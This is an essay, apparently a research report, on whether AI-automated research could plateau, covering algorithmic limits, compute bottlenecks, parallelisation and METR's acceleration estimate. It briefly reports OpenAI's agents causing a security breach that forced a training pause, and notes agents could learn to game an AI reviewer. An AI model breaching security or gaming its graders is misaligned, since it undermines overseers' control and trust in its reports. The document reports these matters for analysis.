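The simplest reason for progress to stop is that the quantity being improved has a maximum. If a kernel uses half of a chip's capacity, as in one of Cunningham and colleagues' examples, research can at most double its speed. Eth and Davidson report that nearly half of the classes of algorithm in one survey had barely become more efficient over several decades. Some of those may already be as efficient as they can be, though others may have attracted little work. Whether there is a maximum also depends on the measure. As a system approaches perfect reliability, its score approaches a limit of 100%, but the average time between its failures grows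 without limit.

Progress can also stop because one necessary part doesn't improve. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take an hour, and AI can speed up only the second. The total never falls below an hour, so training becomes at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce spurts of growth that stall unless AI begins to improve the slow part too. The apple-picking model has a similar limit, because agents working alone never find improvements beyond their reach. And if better algorithms are useful only on bigger computers, a fixed stock of computers also limits progress.

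A third possibility is that effort dies away. If β = 1 and a field's effort starts at R = 1 and halves every year, the total effort ever spent is finite, and A never gets above about 2.4. Progress stops because effort dwindles, not because ideas run out, so this isn't a plateau in the sense used here, which requires effort to continue.

Like the limits on single runs, most of these limits apply to a particular kind of algorithm or machine. Ord distinguishes what the best possible silicon chip could do from what physics allows, and the best neural network from the best use of the same computing power. Physical limits must eventually stop the growth of some quantities, such as the number of calculations a computer of a given size can do each second, but those limits may be many orders of magnitude above what present systems achieve.

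A field can be stuck for practical purposes without any of these limits. If β is 3 and effort stays constant, a field whose first doubling took ten years will need 80 years for the second and 640 for the third. Researchers would see almost no improvement in their lifetimes, and they couldn't tell from their records whether they had reached a ceiling or needed eight times as many colleagues.

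## When is a line of research exhausted?

People may call a line of research exhausted because someone has proved that no better solution exists, because someone has checked every possibility, or only because many attempts have failed. Only a proof or a complete check establishes a limit. In autumn 2026, AI systems got past several supposed limits in computer science that rested largely on failed attempts.

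### Proof, enumeration and failure

The Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion positions. In 2010 Tomas Rokicki and colleagues used symmetry to reduce the number of cases, spent about 35 years of computer time on the rest, and found that 20 turns are enough to solve the cube from any position. Michael Reid had shown in 1995 that one position needs all 20. The smallest number of turns that is enough for every position is therefore 20, and further searching can't lower it.

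Checking every option is possible only when the list is short enough. Ran and colleagues could test all 557,845 ways of choosing four dolphins from a network of 62, but a design with 300 yes-or-no choices has about 2 × 10^90 versions, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A check also covers only the options on the list. An agent that has timed a kernel with every possible block size still hasn't tried every way of writing the kernel.

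A proof that no better method exists can cover infinitely many possibilities, but it has to include methods nobody has thought of yet. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) rejected a published argument that solving SAT, a famous logic problem, takes nearly as long as trying every answer, because they considered its assumption about all possible algorithms unwarranted.

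If *n* independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt is probably below 3/*n*, so a thousand failures suggest a chance below 0.3%. But this limit applies only to the method used in those attempts, and a different method might succeed half the time. For decades, mathematicians widely believed that no arrangement of points could have many more pairs exactly one unit apart than a rescaled square grid. OpenAI's model disproved this in May 2026 with a new construction.

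### The Fourier transform in 2026

The Fourier transform converts *n* measurements of a signal, such as a sound wave, into the strength of each frequency in it. Each of the *n* results is a weighted sum of all the measurements, so computing them directly takes about *n*² steps. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, reuses partial sums and takes about *n* log *n* steps, with logarithms to base 2. For a million measurements, the FFT takes about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

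Whether a faster method exists depends on what counts as a step. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the standard theoretical definition, the linear circuit. Each step, called a gate, takes two measurements or earlier results, multiplies each by a weight (any number), and adds the products. With four measurements, the direct method needs 12 gates and the FFT needs 8.

For 61 years, nobody found a circuit that beat the FFT by more than a constant factor. Nobody had proved that it was close to the best possible either. Nir Ailon's *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation* (2014) explains that researchers knew only the obvious minimum of about *n* steps, unless they made very strong assumptions about the circuit. OpenAI closed the gap from both sides within seven weeks:

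| Period | Gates known to be enough | Gates known to be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 to September 2026 | *n* log *n* | *n* |
| From October 6, 2026 | Very slightly below *n* log *n* | *n* |
| From November 24, 2026 | *n*(log *n*)^(1/2 + ε), for any ε above 0 | A constant × *n*(log *n*)^(1/2) |

The October improvement was tiny. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, gives the new power of log *n* as roughly 0.9999999999999. OpenAI released a similar result for multiplying two *n*-bit numbers, and its first version reduced the power of log *n* from 1 to 1 − 2^(−182). Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, writes that *n* log *n* "was widely believed to be optimal". The new algorithm builds directly on one that he and Joris van der Hoeven published in 2021, so he was well placed to know. He considers the gain enormous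 by the field's standards, because saving any power of log *n*, however small, eventually exceeds the savings from earlier records.

An algorithm gives an upper bound on the number of steps a problem requires. A lower bound is a proof that every possible algorithm needs at least a certain number. When the two match, no search can find an algorithm whose number of steps grows more slowly. For the Fourier transform, they match except for arbitrarily small extra powers of log *n*. That leaves a little room for improvement, but nobody will find a linear circuit that computes the transform with *n*(log *n*)^0.4 gates for all sizes.

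The lower bound covers every circuit by using a property that any small circuit must have. If a circuit had too few gates, the matrix it computes could be split into two simple parts, one whose rows are all combinations of a few rows and one with few nonzero entries. The proof shows that the Fourier transform matrix cannot be split this way.

The linear-circuit model leaves out much of what matters on a real computer, including data movement and memory use, and it allows huge or numerically delicate weights. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that *n* log *n* gates are necessary if no weight is larger than 1. His proof still holds, so the new circuits must use larger weights, which can magnify rounding errors.

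How fast a practical program can be is also still an open question. For a million measurements, log *n* is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so Maier estimates that even a perfect implementation would be at most four to five times faster, before accounting for the unknown constants. The lower bound applies to the number of weighted sums, not single-bit operations, so it doesn't settle the fastest way to multiply whole numbers either.

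### A supposed limit that fell

3-SAT is the logic problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition has the form "at least one of these three is true", where any of the three may be negated. Trying every assignment takes 2^*n* attempts, about a billion for 30 variables. By 2026 the best algorithm took about 1.307^*n* steps, and improvements since 2005 had changed the base, 1.307, only in the fourth decimal place or later.

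In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that, for some constant *c* above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. If it holds, the base of 1.307 might fall further, but not all the way to 1. The main support for the hypothesis was the repeated failure to find a much faster algorithm. Beame (2024) motivates it in his course notes, *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, by citing more than 50 years of effort that had barely improved on brute force.

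The hypothesis fell in October 2026. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI announced its own refutation first, on October 26. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)),

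multiplied by a much smaller factor. The O hides a constant. The hypothesis requires the exponent divided by *n* to stay above some *c*, but log log *n* / √log *n* is about 0.13 when log *n* is 10,000, about 0.02 when log *n* is a million, and keeps falling towards zero.

Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Simplifying a proof is easier than finding one, but the simple versions suggest that people could have found the idea themselves. They probably failed for so long at least partly because they were looking in the wrong places, or because so few were trying to refute something they believed.

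None of this helps anyone solve a real 3-SAT problem faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and an input of that size is far too large for any computer's memory. The refutation removed a reason to think that practical programs can't be improved, but it didn't provide an improvement.

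### What the hypothesis had discouraged

Researchers used the hypothesis and its stronger version, SETH, to argue that many other algorithms were already about as fast as they could be. For example, you can find *k* people who all know one another in a group of *n* by checking every set of *k*, which takes about *n*^*k* steps. The hypothesis implied that no method could do essentially better. SETH implied a similar limit for edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for two texts of *n* letters, and SETH implied that no method could do it in *n*^1.99.

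It is hard to know how many researchers gave up on these problems as a result, but anyone who accepted the hypothesis had little reason to work on them. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that we can't be completely confident in such assumptions. He still thought they pointed to the "extreme hardness" of beating *n*² for edit distance, because computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. In January 2026, *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* called SETH well accepted. The survey also describes several other problems where researchers once thought brute force was unbeatable and later beat it.

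The refutation reopens these questions but doesn't answer them. Fortnow points out that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. The new algorithm also doesn't improve on existing algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

Two other supposed limits also fell that month. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why he believed in all three limits, and suggested weaker conjectures to replace them:

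| Problem | Supposed limit | Result in October 2026 | Suggested new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | *n*² | *n*^1.9992 | *n*^1.5 |
| All-pairs shortest paths | *n*³ | *n*^2.9995 | *n*^2.5 |
| 3-SAT | 2^(*cn*) for some *c* above 0 | 2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)) | 2^(*n*^*c*) for some *c* between 0 and 1 |

Gasarch's notes cite the many people who had tried and failed, which he calls worth noting but not mathematical evidence. He had a better reason for believing P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class NP, so failure to find a fast algorithm for any of them is evidence that 3-SAT has none. Only 15 to 20 problems are tied to 3SUM in this way. Gasarch jokes that his replacement limit for 3SUM will last until an AI finds an algorithm that takes *n*^1.499999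 steps. His replacement limits have no stronger support than the old ones.

### How a new representation or goal reopens a search

A search can seem complete because everyone describes the problem the same way. The October multiplication algorithm, which relies on a Fourier transform, is a good example of changing the description. Vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, explains it with 15 values in a 3 × 5 grid. If you place each value by its position's remainders after division by 3 and by 5, you can do the 15-point transform as short transforms along the rows and then along the columns.

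The usual method finishes one direction before starting the next. The new algorithm carries out matching steps in all directions at once, which turns much of the work into a large batch of a simpler operation called the Walsh transform. Because the transforms in the batch share some work, the algorithm can do them together with slightly less work than they would need separately. People had previously looked for a shorter way to do a single transform. OpenAI's November lower bound also covers batches, so it limits how much further this idea can go.

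Changing the goal can have the same effect. The new lower bound applies to circuits that work for every signal, but many signals contain only a few frequencies. In 2012 Haitham Hassanieh and colleagues described an algorithm for signals that have *n* measurements and only *k* frequencies. It finds those frequencies in about *k* log *n* steps. With 50 frequencies and a million measurements, that is about 1,000 steps multiplied by a constant, possibly fewer than it takes to read the signal. Edit distance can also take less time to compute if an approximate answer is good enough. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists an approximation algorithm from the October release that takes almost linear time.

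### When intelligence helps and when only testing does

In a draft essay, *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, the economist Cunningham argues that AI's effect on innovation depends on how the values of different options are related. He describes the options as locations in a landscape, where height represents value, and distinguishes three types. In a random landscape, knowing the value of one option doesn't help predict the value of any other. In a rugged one, neighbouring options have similar values but distant ones are unrelated. In a regular one, an underlying structure lets a searcher predict the value of distant options from those already tested.

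Suppose a design has 20 yes-or-no choices, which gives about a million versions. In a random landscape, testing 1,000 of them gives a 0.1% chance of finding the best, and intelligence helps only in remembering which have been tried. In a regular landscape, each choice adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the others, so the searcher can test one version, change each choice in turn and work out the best version after 21 tests. In a rugged landscape, the searcher can improve the design step by step but may end up at a local optimum.

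Cunningham's examples of random landscapes include discovering viruses and mapping a genome, which require new observations. He expects AI to help much more with regular landscapes, such as protein folding and the search for candidate drugs. If there is structure to learn, a good prediction is most valuable where each test is expensive, as in drug trials or large training runs, so he disagrees with the view that AI is useful only where testing is cheap.

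The type of landscape also affects how soon a searcher can tell that the search is complete. In the random case, a searcher must test all million versions to prove that nothing better remains, while in the regular case 21 tests are enough, provided the assumed structure is correct. But Cunningham's categories are idealised, and a searcher rarely knows in advance which one applies. A landscape can seem random because nobody has found the right way to describe it, so failed predictions alone don't prove that testing is the only option.

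### Can a whole field run out of directions?

Some lines of research come close to being exhausted. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that there is a maximum rate at which a noisy channel can carry information reliably, and Cunningham notes that modern codes are very close to it. Engineers can still make those codes cheaper or faster to use, but they can't raise the rate much further on the same channel.

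A field with a fixed goal and a finite number of options can be exhausted, but mathematics can't run out of questions in the same way. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a computer could list a consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, those axioms leave some statements unsettled. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some computing problems have no best algorithm, because for every program that solves them, another is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. Blum's problems are artificial, but they rule out any general argument that a search for faster programs must end.

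These theorems don't guarantee a supply of worthwhile questions. A field could plateau in everything people care about while still producing new theorems. In algorithm research, theory advanced more in October and November 2026 than it had in decades, yet most of the new algorithms will not speed up any real program. Whether that counts as continued progress depends on whether the goal is understanding or faster software.

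### Telling an exhausted direction from a stuck searcher

The best evidence that a line of research is exhausted is a lower bound close to the best known result, because the bound applies to every searcher. When the two are far apart, as they were for the Fourier transform until November, a stall could mean either that the direction is exhausted or that the searcher is stuck. The test that Ran and colleagues use for a stuck optimiser can prove that a direction wasn't exhausted, because it relies on a known better solution.

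If no known bound rules out a better solution, how strongly a failed search counts against one depends on how often the system finds solutions that exist. A developer can estimate this rate by testing the system on similar problems whose solutions it hasn't seen. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an improvement exists. If the system finds existing improvements 90% of the time, a failed search lowers that chance to about 9%. If it finds them only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 47%.

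The leading systems may often be closer to the lower figure on hard problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the open problems it attempted for the October release. Some of the others may have no solution in the form the model was looking for, but its failure to solve a particular problem is weak evidence that no such solution exists.

Additional failures are stronger evidence that a line of research is exhausted when the searchers work differently. A thousand runs of one model may share the same blind spot, and so may a thousand researchers who learned the same hypothesis as students. Failures are weaker evidence when the searchers made little effort, and few people work hard on a problem they believe to be impossible.

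The length of a stall is a poor guide to whether a field is exhausted, just as it is for a single run. In October OpenAI proved that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes at most about *n*^2.25 steps. Many experts expected the exponent to fall eventually to 2, although Aaronson saw no strong argument for that. Seven weeks later, OpenAI proved that it cannot go below 2.25, so anyone who spent those weeks trying to lower it was working on an exhausted direction. The FFT, by contrast, had stood for 61 years even though a better method was possible.

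## Which shortages outside the search could halt it?

Research can stall even when good ideas remain and the system can find them, because it also depends on things that more thinking can't supply. AI research needs computing power for experiments, time to run them, a trustworthy way to judge the results, and money. If one of these stays fixed while everything else improves, progress may slow, reach a maximum speed or stop.

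### A step that takes as long as ever

Suppose one cycle of AI research takes ten months, three of which go on a training run that nobody can shorten. If AI makes the other seven months of work ten times as fast, the cycle takes 3.7 months. If AI does that work instantly, the cycle still takes three months, so it is at most 3.3 times as fast as before. In general, if a share *u* of the cycle can't go any faster and the rest goes *s* times as fast, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

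1 / (*u* + (1 − *u*)/*s*),

which never exceeds 1/*u*. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

The law limits the rate of progress but not how far it can go. If each cycle doubles the efficiency of AI software, efficiency grows 2.3-fold a year with ten-month cycles and 16-fold with three-month cycles, for as long as researchers keep finding ways to double it.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading training runs can take three months or longer. Developers can avoid some of this wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient, but there is no direct evidence of how much of the wait these methods can remove. In biology and other fields that study the physical world, the slow step may be an experiment that software cannot speed up.

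### Can more thinking replace computing power?

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, so a laboratory with a sudden surplus of researchers would soon run short of computers. How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can make up for missing experiments, for example by picking better ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, and laboratories respond by using 2% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. The usual formula is

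research effort = (γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where *K* is computing power for research, *L* is research labour by people or AI, and γ is the weight on computing power. With γ = 1/2 and a fixed amount of computing power, extra labour multiplies research effort like this:

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
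| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 (limiting case of the formula) | 10 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | None |

If σ is below 1, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers can raise research effort only to a fixed level. Progress would then continue but keep slowing, according to the growth equation for ideas that get harder to find.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of computing power, companies use about six times as much computing power per employee.

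The second estimate replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies still spent a falling share of their money on wages, as they would if researchers couldn't manage with fewer large experiments. This gives a σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

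The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers need a certain amount of computing power or a certain number of large experiments. The data are too weak to settle it. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. Any other fixed ratio would give the same σ, but σ would differ if the ratio varied. The assumption also holds the number of large experiments constant, so Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong.

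The ratio is in doubt too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, nine times as much as final training runs. The first estimate also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different calculation, the estimate fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1.

A shortage of computing power matters less if researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same computers can run a thousand tests instead of one. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed gain of this kind doesn't remove the limit, so AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests.

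Chan and colleagues report that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But small tests may reveal little about what works at ever larger sizes. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, so small tests may have understated the benefits of some of the best ideas.

Another reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 5.0 at four levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its compute multiplier, which measures how much a researcher gets out of the available computing power, rose as it did more thinking. Newer models may also be better at judging what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues describe a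 comparison in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

Extra thinking also uses chips that could have run experiments, so it has to save more computing power than it uses. On present evidence, a shortage of computing power would slow AI research and might cap its speed, but it wouldn't stop progress while some experiments continued.

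### Research tasks that only people do

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar reasoning to all kinds of research. He treats a project as a set of tasks, with progress depending most on the tasks that go worst. His main examples correspond to a σ of 0.5, which he takes from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study looked at how people's contributions to a team combine, so it is only indirect evidence about how the work of people and machines combines.

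About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, such as equipment. Jones calculates that research would go 2.25 times as fast if machines became infinitely productive at all the tasks this third pays for. A factor of 1.5 comes from eliminating a third of the work, as in Amdahl's law. The other 1.5 comes from spending the money saved on the remaining tasks, but more money wouldn't speed up a training run that takes three months at any price. If AI could improve only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need things like microscopes and buildings, research would go at most 1.44 times as fast.

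The limit on research speed rises steeply as AI takes over tasks that people do now. With infinitely capable AI, research could go 4 times as fast if AI took over a quarter of those tasks, 9 times as fast with half and 225 times as fast with nine-tenths. The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does a few of them.

Jones, an economist, points out that a computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but progress in economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. He expects large gains where thinking is nearly all of the work, as in pure mathematics and software design, and smaller ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments take up much of the effort. In his model, the tasks left to people limit the speed of research but don't halt it.

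### Using a million researchers at once

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems become as good as expert researchers and still cost about as much to run as they do now, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers. Most economic models assume that each doubling of the number of researchers raises research effort by the same percentage. If that percentage is 41%, a million times as many researchers produce a thousand times the effort.

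In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI, 2026), Trammell argues that there is a limit to how much research effort a field can use at any given time. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

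That limit depends on parallelisation technology, Trammell's term for whatever helps researchers divide up their work and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test several changes side by side and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Research can improve this technology and so raise the limit, but perhaps not as fast as the number of AI researchers grows.

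Some AI experiments can't go faster on more computers because each step has to wait for the one before. A training run of a million one-second steps, for example, takes more than 11 days. Extra computers can run other experiments in the meantime. Coordination is a separate problem, because copies of the same model share the same biases and may duplicate one another's work. But copies can also start with the same knowledge and share all their records, so Trammell expects a large one-off gain from replacing people with AI researchers.

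What happens after that depends on how fast the limit rises:

| Growth of parallelisation technology | Result once AI does all the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | Progress accelerates as in the usual models |
| Slower than research effort, but faster than the technology being improved | Progress still accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before, but doesn't keep accelerating |

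The table assumes that progress would otherwise have accelerated. In every row, the limit caps the speed of research at a given time without stopping it. Trammell thinks automated research will probably still produce a technological explosion, but he says researchers have barely studied how quickly the limit rises. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time and seeing when adding more stops helping.

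### When nobody can easily judge the results

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes how this limit affects people who supervise agents. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. Software that coordinates agents can assign some of the tasks, but someone or something still has to judge the results.

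Lambert thinks this will be harder to automate, because agents improve one measure at a time while the best researchers balance many. For example, a model can get better at predicting text without becoming more useful to people. He says more than 90% of the difficulty in the last stages of training is getting the final 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. He therefore expects AI to improve itself, but with growing losses from friction and repeated work, and he expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

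Lambert gives an example of this kind of research in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025). His team added a small set of artificial examples to teach a model to follow instructions, and the model also got better at mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find. A system that measured only how well the model followed instructions would have missed the gains in mathematics and reasoning.

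Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, self-sustaining acceleration is more likely on easily checked tasks, such as software development and mathematics, than across AI's broader abilities. If so, agents may produce more and more open-ended work that people have to assess, without a matching rise in quality.

An imperfect AI reviewer could still help a lot. Suppose agents write 10,000 research reports, 100 of which are worthwhile, and experts have time to read 1,000. If the experts choose at random, they will find about ten worthwhile reports. If an AI reviewer first passes 90% of the worthwhile reports and 9% of the others, the experts can read all 981 that pass and find 90 worthwhile ones. But the benefit would shrink if training taught agents to write reports that pass the reviewer whether or not they are worthwhile. Self-graded rewards carry the same danger.

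A shortage of expert time limits how much open-ended research a laboratory can use. An inability to judge results is more serious, because if neither people nor AI can tell which of two results is better, more attempts won't lead to reliable improvement. That kind of work could then plateau at the level where judgement fails. The plateau may be only temporary if later events reveal the better result. For example, developers may find out that a new training idea works when they use it in a full-sized model, though this would take more time and computing power.

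### If spending on computing power stopped growing

Experiments, training runs and AI researchers all cost money. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while more efficient software has roughly tripled each year what developers can do with the same computing power. Together, these gains come to about 13-fold a year.

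If spending stopped growing, computing power could still increase for a while as chips became cheaper. If computing power stopped growing too, software improving at its current pace would still provide a threefold gain each year. Using Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold gain, progress would slow from about 17 points a year to about 7.

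Software might not keep its pace, however, if the best new methods work only on larger computers. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. If *T* stays at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. A halt in the growth of computing power would then eventually stop progress altogether. They also suggest why this may be too pessimistic. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large computers because they expected to have them, and they could look for other methods if computers stopped growing.

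Spending can't keep growing at its recent rate for long. A budget that starts at 1% of a country's economic output and triples every year would exceed the whole economy in just over four years, unless the economy grew much faster too. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more computers, and leading AI companies' revenue has also been growing about threefold a year. But these companies depend mainly on outside investors, who could lose confidence. Local opposition could also slow growth, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

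Lambert suggests watching how companies divide their computing power. If a little more research brought extremely rapid progress, he argues, companies would put research ahead of serving customers. This is an imperfect sign, since companies need customers to pay for the research. A halt in spending would very probably slow progress, but progress would stop only if better software couldn't make up for the missing computers.

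### Deliberate pauses

People can also hold back research that has all the resources it needs. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that a security breach by the company's own agents had forced it to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that in November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns.

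Several proposals from that autumn would make companies wait before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new leading model can help improve its successor, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

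*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, contains a more detailed version. A company that trained a substantially more capable model would file a digital fingerprint of it with an auditor. The company could then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. It could keep training the model during the wait. annawang warns that delaying training as well would let improvements in algorithms build up unused.

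These waits would have little effect at the present pace but a large one if research accelerated. Suppose new models arrive 120 days apart, and no model can help build its successor until its wait ends. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to up to 134 days, and a 90-day wait to up to 210. If AI cut the 120 days of work to 10, the same waits would make the cycle up to 24 or 100 days long. The actual delay would be shorter, because older models could keep working during the wait. A mandatory wait slows progress and could cap the number of cycles in a year, but it doesn't limit how much each cycle achieves.

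In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants a full pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects it to take many years to make the risks very small, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

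A pause stops progress only among those who follow it. Staff at leading AI companies wrote in a July letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026).

After a delay, faster research could make up some of the lost time. In the scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a laboratory's computing power keeps growing about fourfold a year while its research is paused. After a one-year pause, it can match the pace of a laboratory that never paused by using an eighth of its computing power, where the other laboratory used half at the same stage. If it also used half, it would have four times as much computing power for research at each stage, and its research would go about twice as fast.

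## Has AI research sped up or slowed down since AI began doing part of it?

Two assessments in autumn 2026 found no slowdown in AI progress. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Google DeepMind reported that its own models were improving at a steady rate. If automated research were already running short of ideas, computing power or anything else, progress should be slowing at the companies that rely on it most.

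### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed test scores, headcount, computing power and the use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews with employees. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though AI companies give it free model usage.

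The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
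| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it allows only for errors in each model's score. The second row comes mainly from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. If the true figure is 1.1 times, there was hardly any acceleration to explain.

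METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. A third possibility is that other developers accelerated less.

Anthropic's progress was relatively slow just before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. The unreleased models are evidence against this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could attribute the increase to a single jump when Anthropic produced Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace, but the scores of later internal models make that hard to believe.

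*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR wasn't confident in this finding, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR ruled out each one.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its overall conclusions. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, but readers still have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. The public evidence alone better supports some acceleration at Anthropic than a doubling.

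### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

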